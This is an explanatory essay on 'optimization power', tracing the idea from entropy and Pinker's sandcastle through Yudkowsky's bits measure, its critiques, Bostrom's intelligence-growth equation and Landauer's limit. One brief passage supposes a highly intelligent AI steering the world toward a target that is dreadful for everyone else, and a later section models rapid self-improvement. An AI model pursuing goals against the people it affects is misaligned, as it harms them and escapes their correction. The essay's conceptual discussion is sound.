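# Optimization power and why good outcomes rarely come about by default

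## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

People prefer some states of the world to others, such as health to sickness or a standing house to a burnt one. An argument found in popular physics, philosophy and debates about technology holds that the preferred states are rare among the possible ones and seldom come about without effort, so anyone who wants such a state has to aim for it. Optimization power, a concept from writing on artificial intelligence, measures the effect of that effort by how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been without it.

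The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2016), uses a sandcastle to make the point. If its builder walks away, it will not be there the next day. Wind, waves, seagulls and small children push the grains around, and this destroys the castle even if none of it is meant to, because only a tiny fraction of the ways the grains can be arranged look like a castle.

The *state space* of anything, up to the whole world, is the set of all the states it could be in. For the castle, these are all the possible arrangements of its grains. A *preference ordering* ranks those states from worse to better according to some person, group or process. The builder ranks the castle first. A father looking for a level spot to put up a windbreak ranks flat sand first, so the tide improves the beach for him. How rare the good states are therefore depends on whose ordering one uses.

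An *undirected process* is one whose overall outcome nobody aims at, such as weather, natural selection or a market. Each child on Pinker's beach may know what they want, such as a ball or an ice cream, but none of them is trying to produce the trampled patch they leave behind. *Steering* is deliberate effort to bring about a chosen overall outcome. *Optimization* is a broader term for any process that moves a system up some ordering of its states, whether or not anyone intends it. Natural selection is therefore undirected but still optimizes, because it shifts a population towards forms that leave more offspring, though nobody chose that ranking. The *default distribution* is the set of probabilities that the various outcomes would have without the optimization in question. For the castle, these are the probabilities of the different shapes that wind, tide and passing feet would give the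 sand if nobody were building.

### Four premises

In full, the claim runs like this:

1. The states people prefer are a small share of the possible ones.
2. Undirected processes do not favor those states.
3. Reaching them takes optimization that is aimed at them.
4. That optimization has to be concentrated.

The sandcastle illustrates the first premise, but the second doesn't follow from the first alone. Pinker infers it when he writes that useful states are a tiny sliver of the possibilities, so "it follows" that any disturbance will nudge a system towards disorder or uselessness. That inference holds for sand that the wind shuffles more or less at random, but not for every system. A marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, which is a very small share of the places where it could be. Some processes make rare states likely, so premise 2 needs evidence about the process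 itself, in addition to any count of states.

To support premise 3, Pinker quotes the Texan politician Sam Rayburn, who said that any jackass can kick down a barn but building one takes a carpenter. But the premise requires effort aimed at the preferred state, and good results can also be by-products of effort aimed at something else. A baker who works only for the money still feeds the neighborhood. Anyone who thinks this happens often and on a large scale will also doubt premise 2, since a market full of such bakers is itself an undirected process.

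Pinker never asserts premise 4. He writes of "refuges" of beneficial order, in the plural, and doesn't say who should run them. Someone can believe that good outcomes take hard, deliberate work and also that millions of people should do that work separately.

### Two senses of "concentrated"

Much of the trouble with premise 4 is that "concentrated" optimization can mean either optimization focused on one goal or optimization controlled by a few actors. An argument for focus does not by itself support central control.

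Twenty children who all want to build the same sandcastle can work toward that single goal with nobody in charge, each tipping a bucket of sand wherever the wall looks lowest. A child with sole command of the beach might start a tower, drop it for a moat and then abandon both, so having all the control doesn't guarantee focus. Getting from "we must aim at one thing" to "few people must do the aiming" therefore takes a further premise, such as that large groups cannot coordinate without a commander, or that they will never agree on a goal unless somebody imposes one. Either may be true in a particular case, but neither follows from the fact that few of the possible arrangements of sand are castles.

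### From negative entropy to good futures

The idea started in physics. Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale state, and according to the second law, it never decreases in an isolated system. In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how a living body puts off the decay into inert uniformity that this law would lead us to expect. He answered that an organism keeps getting rid of the entropy it cannot help producing, by taking in well-ordered matter as food and returning it in a degraded form. He described this as feeding on "negative entropy", a phrase that became well known.

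Schrödinger's version of the sandcastle was a library, where the books drift into disorder because people handle them without putting them back, and the drift continues unless somebody stops it. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, and only one of those is alphabetical. By his own account, he wrote the book only to argue that living matter obeys the known laws of physics and probably involves further laws that nobody had yet found. He also didn't use "order" to mean usefulness. A colleague, F. Simon, objected that the argument could not explain why people eat organic compounds instead of charcoal. Schrödinger conceded the point and added that a lump of coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also extremely well ordered as a physicist understands the word, even though people can't eat it.

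In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the physics to society. He wrote that the universe as a whole runs down but contains local islands where organization grows for a while, including living things and some machines. Such machines resist disorder by what he called feedback, which is control based on actual results. For example, an elevator's outer door should open because the car is there, not merely because someone has sent the order that should have brought it to that floor. Wiener named the wider study of control and communication "cybernetics", after the Greek word for a steersman.

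He wanted the picture partly for a science of society that would study the messages passing between people and machines, and partly to correct the American faith in progress. He thought many Americans assumed that progress continues by itself and is good by definition, and statistical physics offers no such guarantee. He still saw no reason to despair, because people live on one of the islands of order and can reasonably care more about it than about the universe at large. The disorder around them is also a passive obstacle. Unlike a human opponent, it does not adapt once a scientist understands how it works.

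Wiener also made an observation that complicates premise 2. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had pointed out that a haphazardly built machine passes quickly through its unstable states and lingers in the nearly stable ones, so it comes to look purposeful although nobody gave it a purpose. Wiener compared this to Darwin's natural selection, a pruning that leaves well-adapted forms behind. In both cases an undirected process arrives at working, patterned states, though not necessarily ones that people would want. Wiener was also wary about the control of power. In an open letter of 1947, which a later edition of the book reprints, he refused to give a missile researcher a copy of one of his wartime papers. He wrote that the experience of the atomic bomb had shown that scientists end up handing unlimited powers to the people they least trust with them.

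A few decades later, this vocabulary became a creed for the Extropians, a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians whom The Observer (1995) described as devoted to fighting entropy. Tom Morrow had coined "extropy" in January 1988 for a movement towards greater information. Morrow (1997) recalled in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* that he passed over the existing word "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical meaning. In *The current definition of "extropy"*, Max More (1996), the group's president, openly called the term a metaphor for the kinds of things people value and warned against "pseudo-precision". The Extropians were therefore using a word that sounded like physics to mean whatever they valued, rather than order in the physicist's sense.

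The extropians valued endless improvement, including longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. He told readers to take charge of creating a better future, because faith that God or the state will provide one makes people passive. That is close to premise 3. But he was equally firm that no group of experts can understand and control a whole society, and he preferred many simultaneous experiments to any central plan. He wanted a great deal of optimization and opposed concentrations of coercive power. His movement is a less clear example of focus without control than the twenty children. Extropy combines several goods, and More refused to describe a finished utopia, so his followers shared a general direction more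 than a specific goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, kept the arithmetic but dropped the assumption that order is the goal. He set out the idea in blog posts in 2008, including *Optimization and the Singularity* in June and *Measuring Optimization Power* in October. In the October post, he takes a ranking of outcomes, which can be anyone's, and measures how small a target a process hits within the space of possible outcomes. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. By a given ranking, things can easily get better over time even though total physical entropy keeps rising.

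Yudkowsky intended this as the foundation for an account of intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains. An observer who knows a powerful mind's preferences should expect it to steer the world towards states that it ranks highly. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone else would like those states, so a mind can be highly intelligent and hit a tiny target that is dreadful for everyone else.

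Pinker's purposes, eight years later, were moral and political. He argued that if there are so many more ways for things to go wrong than to go right, misfortune may be nobody's fault, and people can stop looking for someone to punish. This adds a moral lesson to Wiener's idea of planless disorder. Pinker thinks we need to explain wealth rather than poverty, because poverty is the state people start from. Nor does he take unsolved problems as a sign that someone is ruining the country, and he thinks it is better to work on them than "to start a conflagration and hope for the best". Counting states supports the modest claim that a disaster does not need a culprit. It cannot show that a particular disaster had none, since houses burn down through arson as well as bad wiring. How much the second law itself contributes to the argument is a question for physics.

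In *Embracing the Improbable* (The Technium, 2021), Kevin Kelly applies the same idea to imagination. He asks why people can picture catastrophe in detail but find a good future so hard to describe. He answers that ruin is the likely course and therefore familiar, while every good thing lies on a narrow and unexpected path. He calls the growth of order amid general decay "exotropy", and he wants readers to be more willing to believe in improbable things. A later version of the essay adds that readers should become improbable themselves, since AI trained on past human output is good at whatever is expected.

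This argument has a flaw, because Premise 1 concerns the share of possible futures that are good, and the difficulty of guessing any one future tells us little about that share. Any future, good or horrible, becomes improbable once you describe it in enough detail, so a particular war is as unlikely as a particular golden age. Kelly partly concedes this when he remarks that the present moment was statistically improbable a year earlier. He also grants that being improbable is not enough without being useful, and judging usefulness requires a preference ordering, which odds alone don't supply. He expects life's long chain of improbable events to continue.

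People today draw different conclusions from these ideas. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that very good futures are a narrow target, so they favor deliberately steering towards one. Those who would protect existing institutions first can cite Pinker's warning about conflagrations and Rayburn's barn, which is quicker to kick down than to build. Effective accelerationists, an online movement of technology enthusiasts, trust competition and growth to produce a good future without anyone steering the whole.

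## How can optimization power be measured?

Yudkowsky's measure takes two inputs: a preference ordering, and a way to work out how much of the state space any group of outcomes fills. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, counting them is enough. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* then goes as follows. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, including that outcome itself. Divide by the total number of outcomes. Then take the base-2 logarithm of this share and reverse its sign, which turns the share into a number of bits:

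optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Optimization power can be measured in *bits*. Each bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Landing in the best half of the outcomes takes 1 bit, the best quarter 2 bits, and the best thousandth about 10.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel use the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a share of one quarter, so the result is 2 bits. The whole scale for eight outcomes looks like this:

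| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.7 |
| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.4 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.2 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

The shelf of ten books has 3,628,800 possible orders. If the owner likes alphabetical order best, anyone who sorts the shuffled books that way achieves about 21.8 bits. Sorting two such shelves achieves twice as many bits, because the chances multiply and the bits therefore add.

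The score of a nearly right shelf depends on how the owner ranks the other orders. Suppose the owner ranks them by how many swaps between neighboring books it would take to put them in alphabetical order. Nine orders are one swap away, so a shelf with one neighboring pair reversed is among the best ten and scores about 18.5 bits. If another owner finds every order except the alphabetical one equally useless, the same shelf scores zero, because every possible order is at least as good.

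### Adding a default distribution

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. This is right for well-shuffled books, but in most cases some outcomes are more likely than others. Yudkowsky allowed for this by comparing the outcome with "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel include this measure in their definition as a default distribution. They define optimization power as minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. A score of 2 bits means there was a one in four chance of doing at least this well by default.

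Suppose the library's readers are careful enough that the shelf has a one in four chance of being in alphabetical order at closing time even if no librarian touches it. A librarian who makes sure of the order then adds 2 bits instead of 21.8, because the default has changed, even though the books and the ranking are the same. The accuracy of a figure in bits therefore depends on the default being right, and finding the right default is a hard problem.

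People choosing what to do also need to score actions, whose outcomes are usually uncertain. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the power of an action as the average of the bits for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With the eight outcomes above, an action that is equally likely to lead to the best or the fourth best has an expected power of 2 bits, the same as an action certain to lead to the second best.

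This average starts from zero at the worst outcome, so someone who picks one of the eight outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, even though they do no better than the default. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimization, also measures the change between two states by subtracting the bits of the first from the bits of the second. By this measure, a person who finds the shelf with one neighboring pair reversed and corrects it has contributed 3.3 bits, rather than the full 21.8 bits of the sorted shelf.

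Yudkowsky also wanted to use the figure as evidence. It measures how surprising an outcome would be if nothing was optimizing, so he took a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that something was. But anyone can make up a ranking after the fact. Someone who tosses a coin 30 times and then claims to have wanted that exact sequence scores 30 bits without optimizing anything. Yudkowsky's answer was that a supposed goal is justified only if stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next by more than the length of that statement.

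Even with a ranking fixed in advance, more bits are not always stronger evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on his post imagined knowing beforehand that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though it had less than one chance in a thousand of coming about by default. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outcome was with an optimizer compared with how likely it was without one, and bits measure only the second likelihood.

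### What the bits leave out

Much of the criticism appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In May 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, asked there whether anyone had a fully defined measure. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

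Some readers replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a flaw in the measure. If half of all possible solutions already achieve 99 percent of what anyone could achieve, a hundred more bits of searching can't add much. They were right, but their reply also concedes that we can't infer from a state's rarity how much anyone would gain by reaching it, which is important for arguments about good futures.

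Measuring optimization power without the size of the gains can rank a worse action above a better one. Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely by default, worth 0, 3 and 4. One action secures the middle outcome, and another gives even odds of the best and the worst. The second action is worth less on average (2 rather than 3) but scores higher (0.79 bits rather than 0.58). Armstrong had noticed a similar problem in a longer critique in June 2012. In his example, raising the value of the best of eight outcomes from 7 to ten trillion left its score at 3 bits.

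The calculation also leaves out effort. Somebody could sort the ten books by shuffling them repeatedly until they came out in alphabetical order. At one shuffle a second, this would take six weeks on average, whereas a person who uses the alphabet needs a couple of minutes. Both methods score 21.8 bits. One of Yudkowsky's early critics said that the quantity should not be called "power" because it does not include the number of trials.

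In the discussion under Armstrong's post of May 2012, a defender of the measure answered that limits on time and memory count indirectly. A machine that searches every possibility in turn, and that will be destroyed if it has produced nothing within a year, will produce nothing and score zero. This works for scoring a particular machine with given hardware and a deadline, but not for measuring how good a search method is in general. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a group that studies the theory of agents, avoids this problem by reserving the term "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. On this definition, the person who sorts scores about 30,000 times higher than the person who shuffles.

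Reaching a target can take physical effort as well as time. A commenter on another LessWrong post imagined a wall of a hundred cubbyholes, ten rows of ten, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another in the top row. Each target is a single arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting.

The number of bits also doesn't reflect how hard a solution is to compute. Finding the number that makes a sum come out right is much easier than finding a setting of a thousand switches that satisfies a long list of logical conditions, which can be extremely hard. Computer scientists have long suspected that no quick general method exists for the second task. But a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the two tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of succeeding at each, which makes them worth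 the same number of bits.

Yudkowsky defended the measure by arguing that effort depends on who is searching. Chess is hard for a person, but it might look trivial to a mind that could solve it with a short program. People also tend to think a solution is probable if they find it obvious, however hard it would be for a chimpanzee, so their sense of what is impressive differs from the count. He said he was measuring only the size of the target, not the search for it. That makes the measure coherent, but it also means that nobody can infer from the bits alone that a state will be hard to reach.

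An extreme case came up in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose someone has two buttons, one that brings about the world they rank highest and one that gives them a taco. Pressing either takes the same finger movement, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Armstrong's version was that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He did not count that against the measure, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it might have been in other circumstances.

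A realistic default distribution helps somewhat. If somebody was going to lean on the first button by accident anyway, the wonderful world was already likely, and pressing the button on purpose adds little. But if the button was well guarded, the outcome was improbable mostly because the button had to exist and this person had to reach it. Whoever built the button did most of the optimization, but the score for the final press includes it.

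Finally, the score depends on how many bad outcomes one lists. In an example from Armstrong's June critique, a machine has to print a number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints zero. This scores about 33 bits if its printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, although printing zero is no harder in the second case.

### Repairs that use utilities

A natural response to the first of these faults is to replace the ranking with numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another. In decision theory, these numbers are called *utilities*. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some set of utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the unit or the zero point, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If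 you double all of someone's utilities, or add 90 to each, they still describe the same preferences. A measure of optimization that changes when you do this depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Altair ran into this problem in 2012, when he tried to measure optimization by the growth of expected utility relative to its current level. A rise from 10 to 15 is a 50% gain, but if 90 is added to every utility, the same improvement is a rise from 100 to 105, a 5% gain.

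MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to get around this problem by measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards. They calculated what fraction of the default expected utility, measured this way, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converted that fraction into bits. If the eight outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0 through 7, the utilities add up to 28. The best two outcomes account for 13 of the 28, so getting the second best is worth 1.1 bits. Doubling the utilities or adding 90 to each of them doesn't change this result.

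The problem comes from the worst outcome. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the eight real outcomes are between 1,000 and 1,007 above the minimum, and the best two hold almost exactly a quarter of the total. Adding this impossible outcome therefore changes the score of the second best outcome to 2 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that adding an imaginary bad outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. By their own formula, however, as the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's original count would give. The differences between the real outcomes matter less, until only their ranking and probabilities count, so the repair loses the sensitivity to those differences that it was meant to add.

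John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, took a different approach in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), starting from the theory of codes. An efficient code gives short labels to likely things and long labels to unlikely ones. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for the common letter "e" and four signals for the rare "q". In the best possible code, something with probability *P* gets a label of −log₂ *P* bits.

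Wentworth proposes choosing the probabilities by desirability, using an imaginary model of the world in which good states are likely and bad ones unlikely. The best code for that model gives good states short labels and bad states long ones. A plot with a finished house then has a shorter label than a plot with a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world in this code. For any set of utilities, there is a model for which maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. Pursuing a goal therefore means making the world resemble a particular model of it.

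Wentworth's measure gives real bits, but their size still depends on the scale chosen for utility. Suppose the house has a utility of 1 and the lumber 0. If each extra point of utility doubles the probability in the model, the house gets two thirds and the lumber one third, and their labels differ in length by 1 bit. Doubling the utilities changes nobody's preferences, but the probabilities become four fifths and one fifth, and the labels differ by 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that this holds in general, because the number of extra bits one action gets over another is just its extra expected utility. Wentworth had noted that a whole family of models fits any one set of preferences, and he was looking for better foundations for a theory of agents more than for a unit of measurement.

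In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether any measure based on utilities could do better. They listed what it should satisfy:

- A small change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a small change in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was by default scores zero.
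- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Tossing a coin between two actions scores the average of the two.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that it should offer more than expected utility already does. But they proved that any measure meeting all six formal conditions is just expected utility, with the default as its zero point and some choice of unit. An example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes.

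The proof starts with the coin toss. If choosing between two actions by tossing a coin always scores the average of their scores, then an action's score must be the average of some number attached to each outcome. If better actions also always score higher, these numbers must rank every gamble as the original utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they can then differ from those utilities only in their unit and zero point.

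The impossibility result is not quite final, because "interesting" has no formal definition and a cleverly chosen unit might still turn out to be useful. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took their theorem as moderately strong evidence against that. The theorem does not apply to Yudkowsky's own measure, which violates half the conditions on the list. His measure does not depend on the unit or zero point, and it averages over coin tosses. But it jumps when two outcomes become tied, gives a positive score for doing nothing, and sometimes scores the worse action higher, as in the example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4.

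One way out, suggested by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, is to drop the condition about averages. In his version, an action's score is the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would have achieved a result at least as good. An action that changes the world drastically for a modest gain scores low, because a smaller disturbance would have done as well. This version satisfies the other five conditions, but it loses part of the original analogy with information, because it no longer gives each outcome a score from which an action's score can be worked out. The disturbance, as defined, also becomes infinite when an action rules out something that could have happened by default. Anyone certain to get the single best outcome therefore scores infinitely many bits, whether they are choosing from ten books or two.

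Others prefer to rank outcomes without assigning them utilities. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why this is difficult. A ranking alone is not enough to determine whether an even chance of the best or worst of three outcomes is better than getting the middle one for certain. It is also not enough to determine whether a system that does well early and badly later has optimized more than one that does the reverse, unless someone first chooses when to judge them. One can get numbers by using Yudkowsky's bits as values and adding them up over time, but this means maximizing a numerical reward again, which using only a ranking was meant to avoid.

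In October 2025, Dovetail's page still said that researchers had not agreed on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. Where the ranking and the default are clear, as with the ten books, Yudkowsky's count still gives a definite measure of how unlikely it was that things would turn out this well by default. He never expected exact figures for most real problems and thought of the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods with. Armstrong took a similar view in an October 2014 comment on *What is optimization power, formally?*, where he called optimization power a good informal concept, and a better one than intelligence, as long as nobody takes it too literally.

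### Bostrom's use of the phrase

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same words for something else in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wants to know how quickly a machine that is about as intelligent as a person might become far more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, gives his model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

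Optimization power here is the effort spent making the system smarter, whether by engineers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Neither definition involves a ranking of outcomes or a default distribution. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. *What is optimization power, formally?* goes further and objects that the equation is an empty definition, because it explains one vague term using others.

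The equation can still show how assumptions lead to conclusions. If the system does more of the work as it gets smarter, and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, for instance because the easy improvements come first, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may fall around the human level and rise again later. Without units, the equation cannot show which of them is right.

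Bostrom's quantity differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in that it describes what goes into a process rather than what comes out. The person who shuffles books for six weeks puts in far more effort than the person who sorts them in two minutes, but both get the same 21.8 bits. A large effort is also not by itself evidence of a large number of bits, because it may produce little. For example, when Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several indicators of technical progress, she saw surprisingly little relationship between them, though she looked only briefly and did not try to explain it.

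## What do entropy and the second law of thermodynamics add to the argument?

The second law, by which thermodynamic entropy never decreases, applies only to isolated systems, which exchange neither energy nor matter with their surroundings. The physicist Rudolf Clausius, who coined the word "entropy" in 1865, measured a change in entropy as the heat that flows into something divided by its temperature. (The temperature has to start from absolute zero, in kelvins, so a warm room is at about 300 K.) Ludwig Boltzmann tied this quantity to a count of states:

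S = k ln W

A *microstate* specifies the position and motion of every particle, and *W* is the number of microstates that fit what we can see of the system as a whole. Boltzmann's constant, *k*, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and converts the count into the units of heat and temperature.

Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. Removing the partition gives each molecule twice as much room. With *N* molecules, the number of microstates grows by a factor of 2ᴺ, and the entropy rises by *N* × *k* ln 2. The gas could in principle gather in the left half again, but even with 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all there at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and a liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

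This prediction requires an assumption about how the molecules move as well as a count of their possible arrangements. Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, explains that Boltzmann's proof assumed that molecules collide at random, although the mechanics of his day was fully deterministic. Josef Loschmidt objected that if every molecule reversed its velocity, the gas would return to its earlier state, and the laws of motion allow this just as readily as the original motion. Kastner argues that quantum theory supplies real randomness, while others think the randomness only reflects what observers don't know. Physicists need an assumption about the motion on either view, just as premise 2 needs one about weather or markets.

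### From heat to poverty

Pinker bases his view of misfortune and poverty on the second law. He equates useful states with orderly ones and expects any disturbance of a system to do harm, whether it is "a random jiggling of its parts or a whack from the outside". He argues that poverty is the default because matter doesn't arrange itself into houses or clothes, and other living things do all they can to avoid becoming our food. The point about food comes from evolution, which he mentions alongside entropy. A deer runs away because its ancestors survived by running, and we couldn't predict that behavior by counting microstates.

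The second law also doesn't cover a blow from outside, because a system that can be hit from outside isn't isolated. The chemist Frank Lambert, in *Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms*, goes further and denies that scattering objects changes their thermodynamic entropy at all. Shuffling a new deck doesn't change the entropy of the cards, and hauling the stones of the Great Pyramid all over Egypt wouldn't change theirs. He applies a test from K. G. Denbigh, checking whether the process involves a reversible heat effect or changes the number of energy states open to the system. Moving a card does neither, since its molecules have the same energy states available as before. The entropy increase occurs in the dealer, whose muscles turn chemical energy into heat.

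Lambert adds that cards and books don't tend to scatter by themselves. Gas molecules collide constantly, which keeps changing their arrangement, but a deck in a drawer stays in order until something moves it. The new arrangement then depends on what moves the objects. Wind scatters a pile of papers and a clerk files it, but total entropy rises in both cases.

One could still count the possible orders as microstates, which would give a shuffled deck a tiny amount of extra entropy. By Boltzmann's formula, shuffling the shelf of ten books would add *k* ln 3,628,800, or about 2 × 10⁻²² joules per kelvin. Warming the books with a single joule of heat at 300 K would add more than ten million trillion times as much.

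Entropy is also a poor guide to what looks orderly. Dan Styer's *Entropy as Disorder* (2019) describes a bottle of Italian salad dressing left standing until it reaches equilibrium. Its entropy is then at its maximum, yet the oil lies neatly on top of the vinegar. When a shaken bottle settles, the heavier droplets sink and the energy of their fall turns into heat, which makes more microstates available than the layering removes. Similarly, a bowl of jagged ice shards has less entropy than the smooth water it melts into.

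Styer also scattered 169 squares at random over a grid of 1,225 sites, once freely and once under a rule that no two could be neighbors. Free scattering allows more arrangements, so it has the higher entropy. He showed one pattern of each kind to hundreds of people, including physics teachers and researchers, and most of them thought the second kind had the higher entropy. Its evenly spread squares seemed random to them, while the freely scattered squares formed clumps and gaps that looked like a design. Styer traces the idea that entropy is disorder to Hermann von Helmholtz, who wrote about gases in 1882. The idea works for a gas as long as no outside force acts on it. Styer suspects that the historian Henry Adams did the most to extend it to everything else.

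Styer points out in *Concerning entropy* that a particular tidy room and a particular messy one both have zero entropy, because each is a single arrangement and ln 1 = 0. Only classes of arrangements can differ in entropy. The class "tidy" is small because people call few arrangements tidy, so their preferences determine which arrangements are counted.

The Earth isn't isolated either. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, and the Earth sends roughly the same amount of energy back into space at about 255 K. By Clausius's ratio, the outgoing radiation carries away more than twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight brings in. Entropy on Earth can therefore fall without breaking the law. Pinker allows for this, since he wants people to use energy to extend their refuges of order. But the same sunlight grows wheat and fades curtains, so the second law alone doesn't tell us whether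 life here will get better or worse. (A hypothesis called dissipative adaptation, according to which flows of energy favor certain structures, would need evidence of its own.)

Iron rusts, food spoils and bodies lose heat, and the second law does imply that keeping any of them in a usable state takes a supply of energy and somewhere to put the waste heat. But every real process raises total entropy, whether its results are good or bad, including building a barn and kicking one down. The law holds equally in rich and poor countries, so it can't explain the difference between them, or why a rich country sometimes becomes poor.

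The argument from numbers still works as an analogy, and it is a good reason not to poke around inside a watch at random. But it comes from probability and would hold even in a world without heat. It also applies only when the disturbance is unrelated to what people want.

### Moving entropy to where nobody minds it

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky draws on the physics of entropy without equating entropy with badness. He describes an entropy relative to a preference ordering, which falls as a system moves into higher-ranked states. This relative entropy can fall while physical entropy rises, because people care about physical entropy in only some places.

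He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0), when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty from it. That bit has to go somewhere, and a single photon of waste heat, which nobody cares about, can carry it off into space.

The bit can't vanish, because the microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. In the simplest version of the example, a photon leaves if the switch had to move, and none leaves if the switch was already at 1. The two possible starting states still lead to two different final states, but the world is saved in both.

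Yudkowsky adds that this works only because we care about some things in the universe and not others. Suppose someone would accept nothing except a switch at 1 *and* no photon. They had an even chance of getting that combination before they acted, and they have the same chance afterwards. Reversible laws only move probabilities from one microstate to another, so no action can make an exact microstate more likely than the most likely one was at the start. A person who demanded one particular arrangement of every particle in the universe could therefore achieve practically nothing. But someone who cared about every detail and would accept many different combinations could still make some progress.

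Real people don't have such preferences, but they disagree about what is safe to ignore. A refrigerator cools the milk by heating the kitchen, which its owner may like in winter but not in summer. A power station that warms a river puts its waste entropy into something anglers care about.

Physicists make a similar distinction within a computer. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett separates the parts whose state encodes data from all the other motions in the machine and its surroundings. Erasing random data moves entropy from the data into those other motions, usually as heat.

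### The cost in energy

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Modern computers use about a billion times more energy than this, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). Experimenters have come close to the limit with microscopic particles and tiny magnets when they erased slowly. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026), which reviews these experiments, emphasizes that the limit applies to erasing a bit, not to keeping it in memory.

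Sorting the ten shuffled books removes 21.8 bits of uncertainty. If no record of the old order remains, the sorting must release at least 21.8 times Landauer's minimum heat for one bit, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Lifting a single 1 kg book by 30 cm takes about 3 joules, nearly 50 million trillion times as much.

Almost all the energy used in tidying therefore goes into lifting the books, overcoming friction and working the muscles, which has little to do with how rare the tidy state is. At Landauer's limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum energy is also the same for any other fixed order of the books, including one their owner hates. The second law does set a minimum energy for reaching a rare state, but it is far too small to explain why people find such states hard to reach.

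Bennett explains that the energy required depends on what is already known. Erasing a random bit only transfers its entropy to the surroundings, and a slow enough process could in principle reverse the transfer. Erasing a bit of known value is wasteful, because the same change could have happened reversibly. So a librarian with a list of the shuffled positions could in theory sort the shelf using less than 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, as long as they kept the list.

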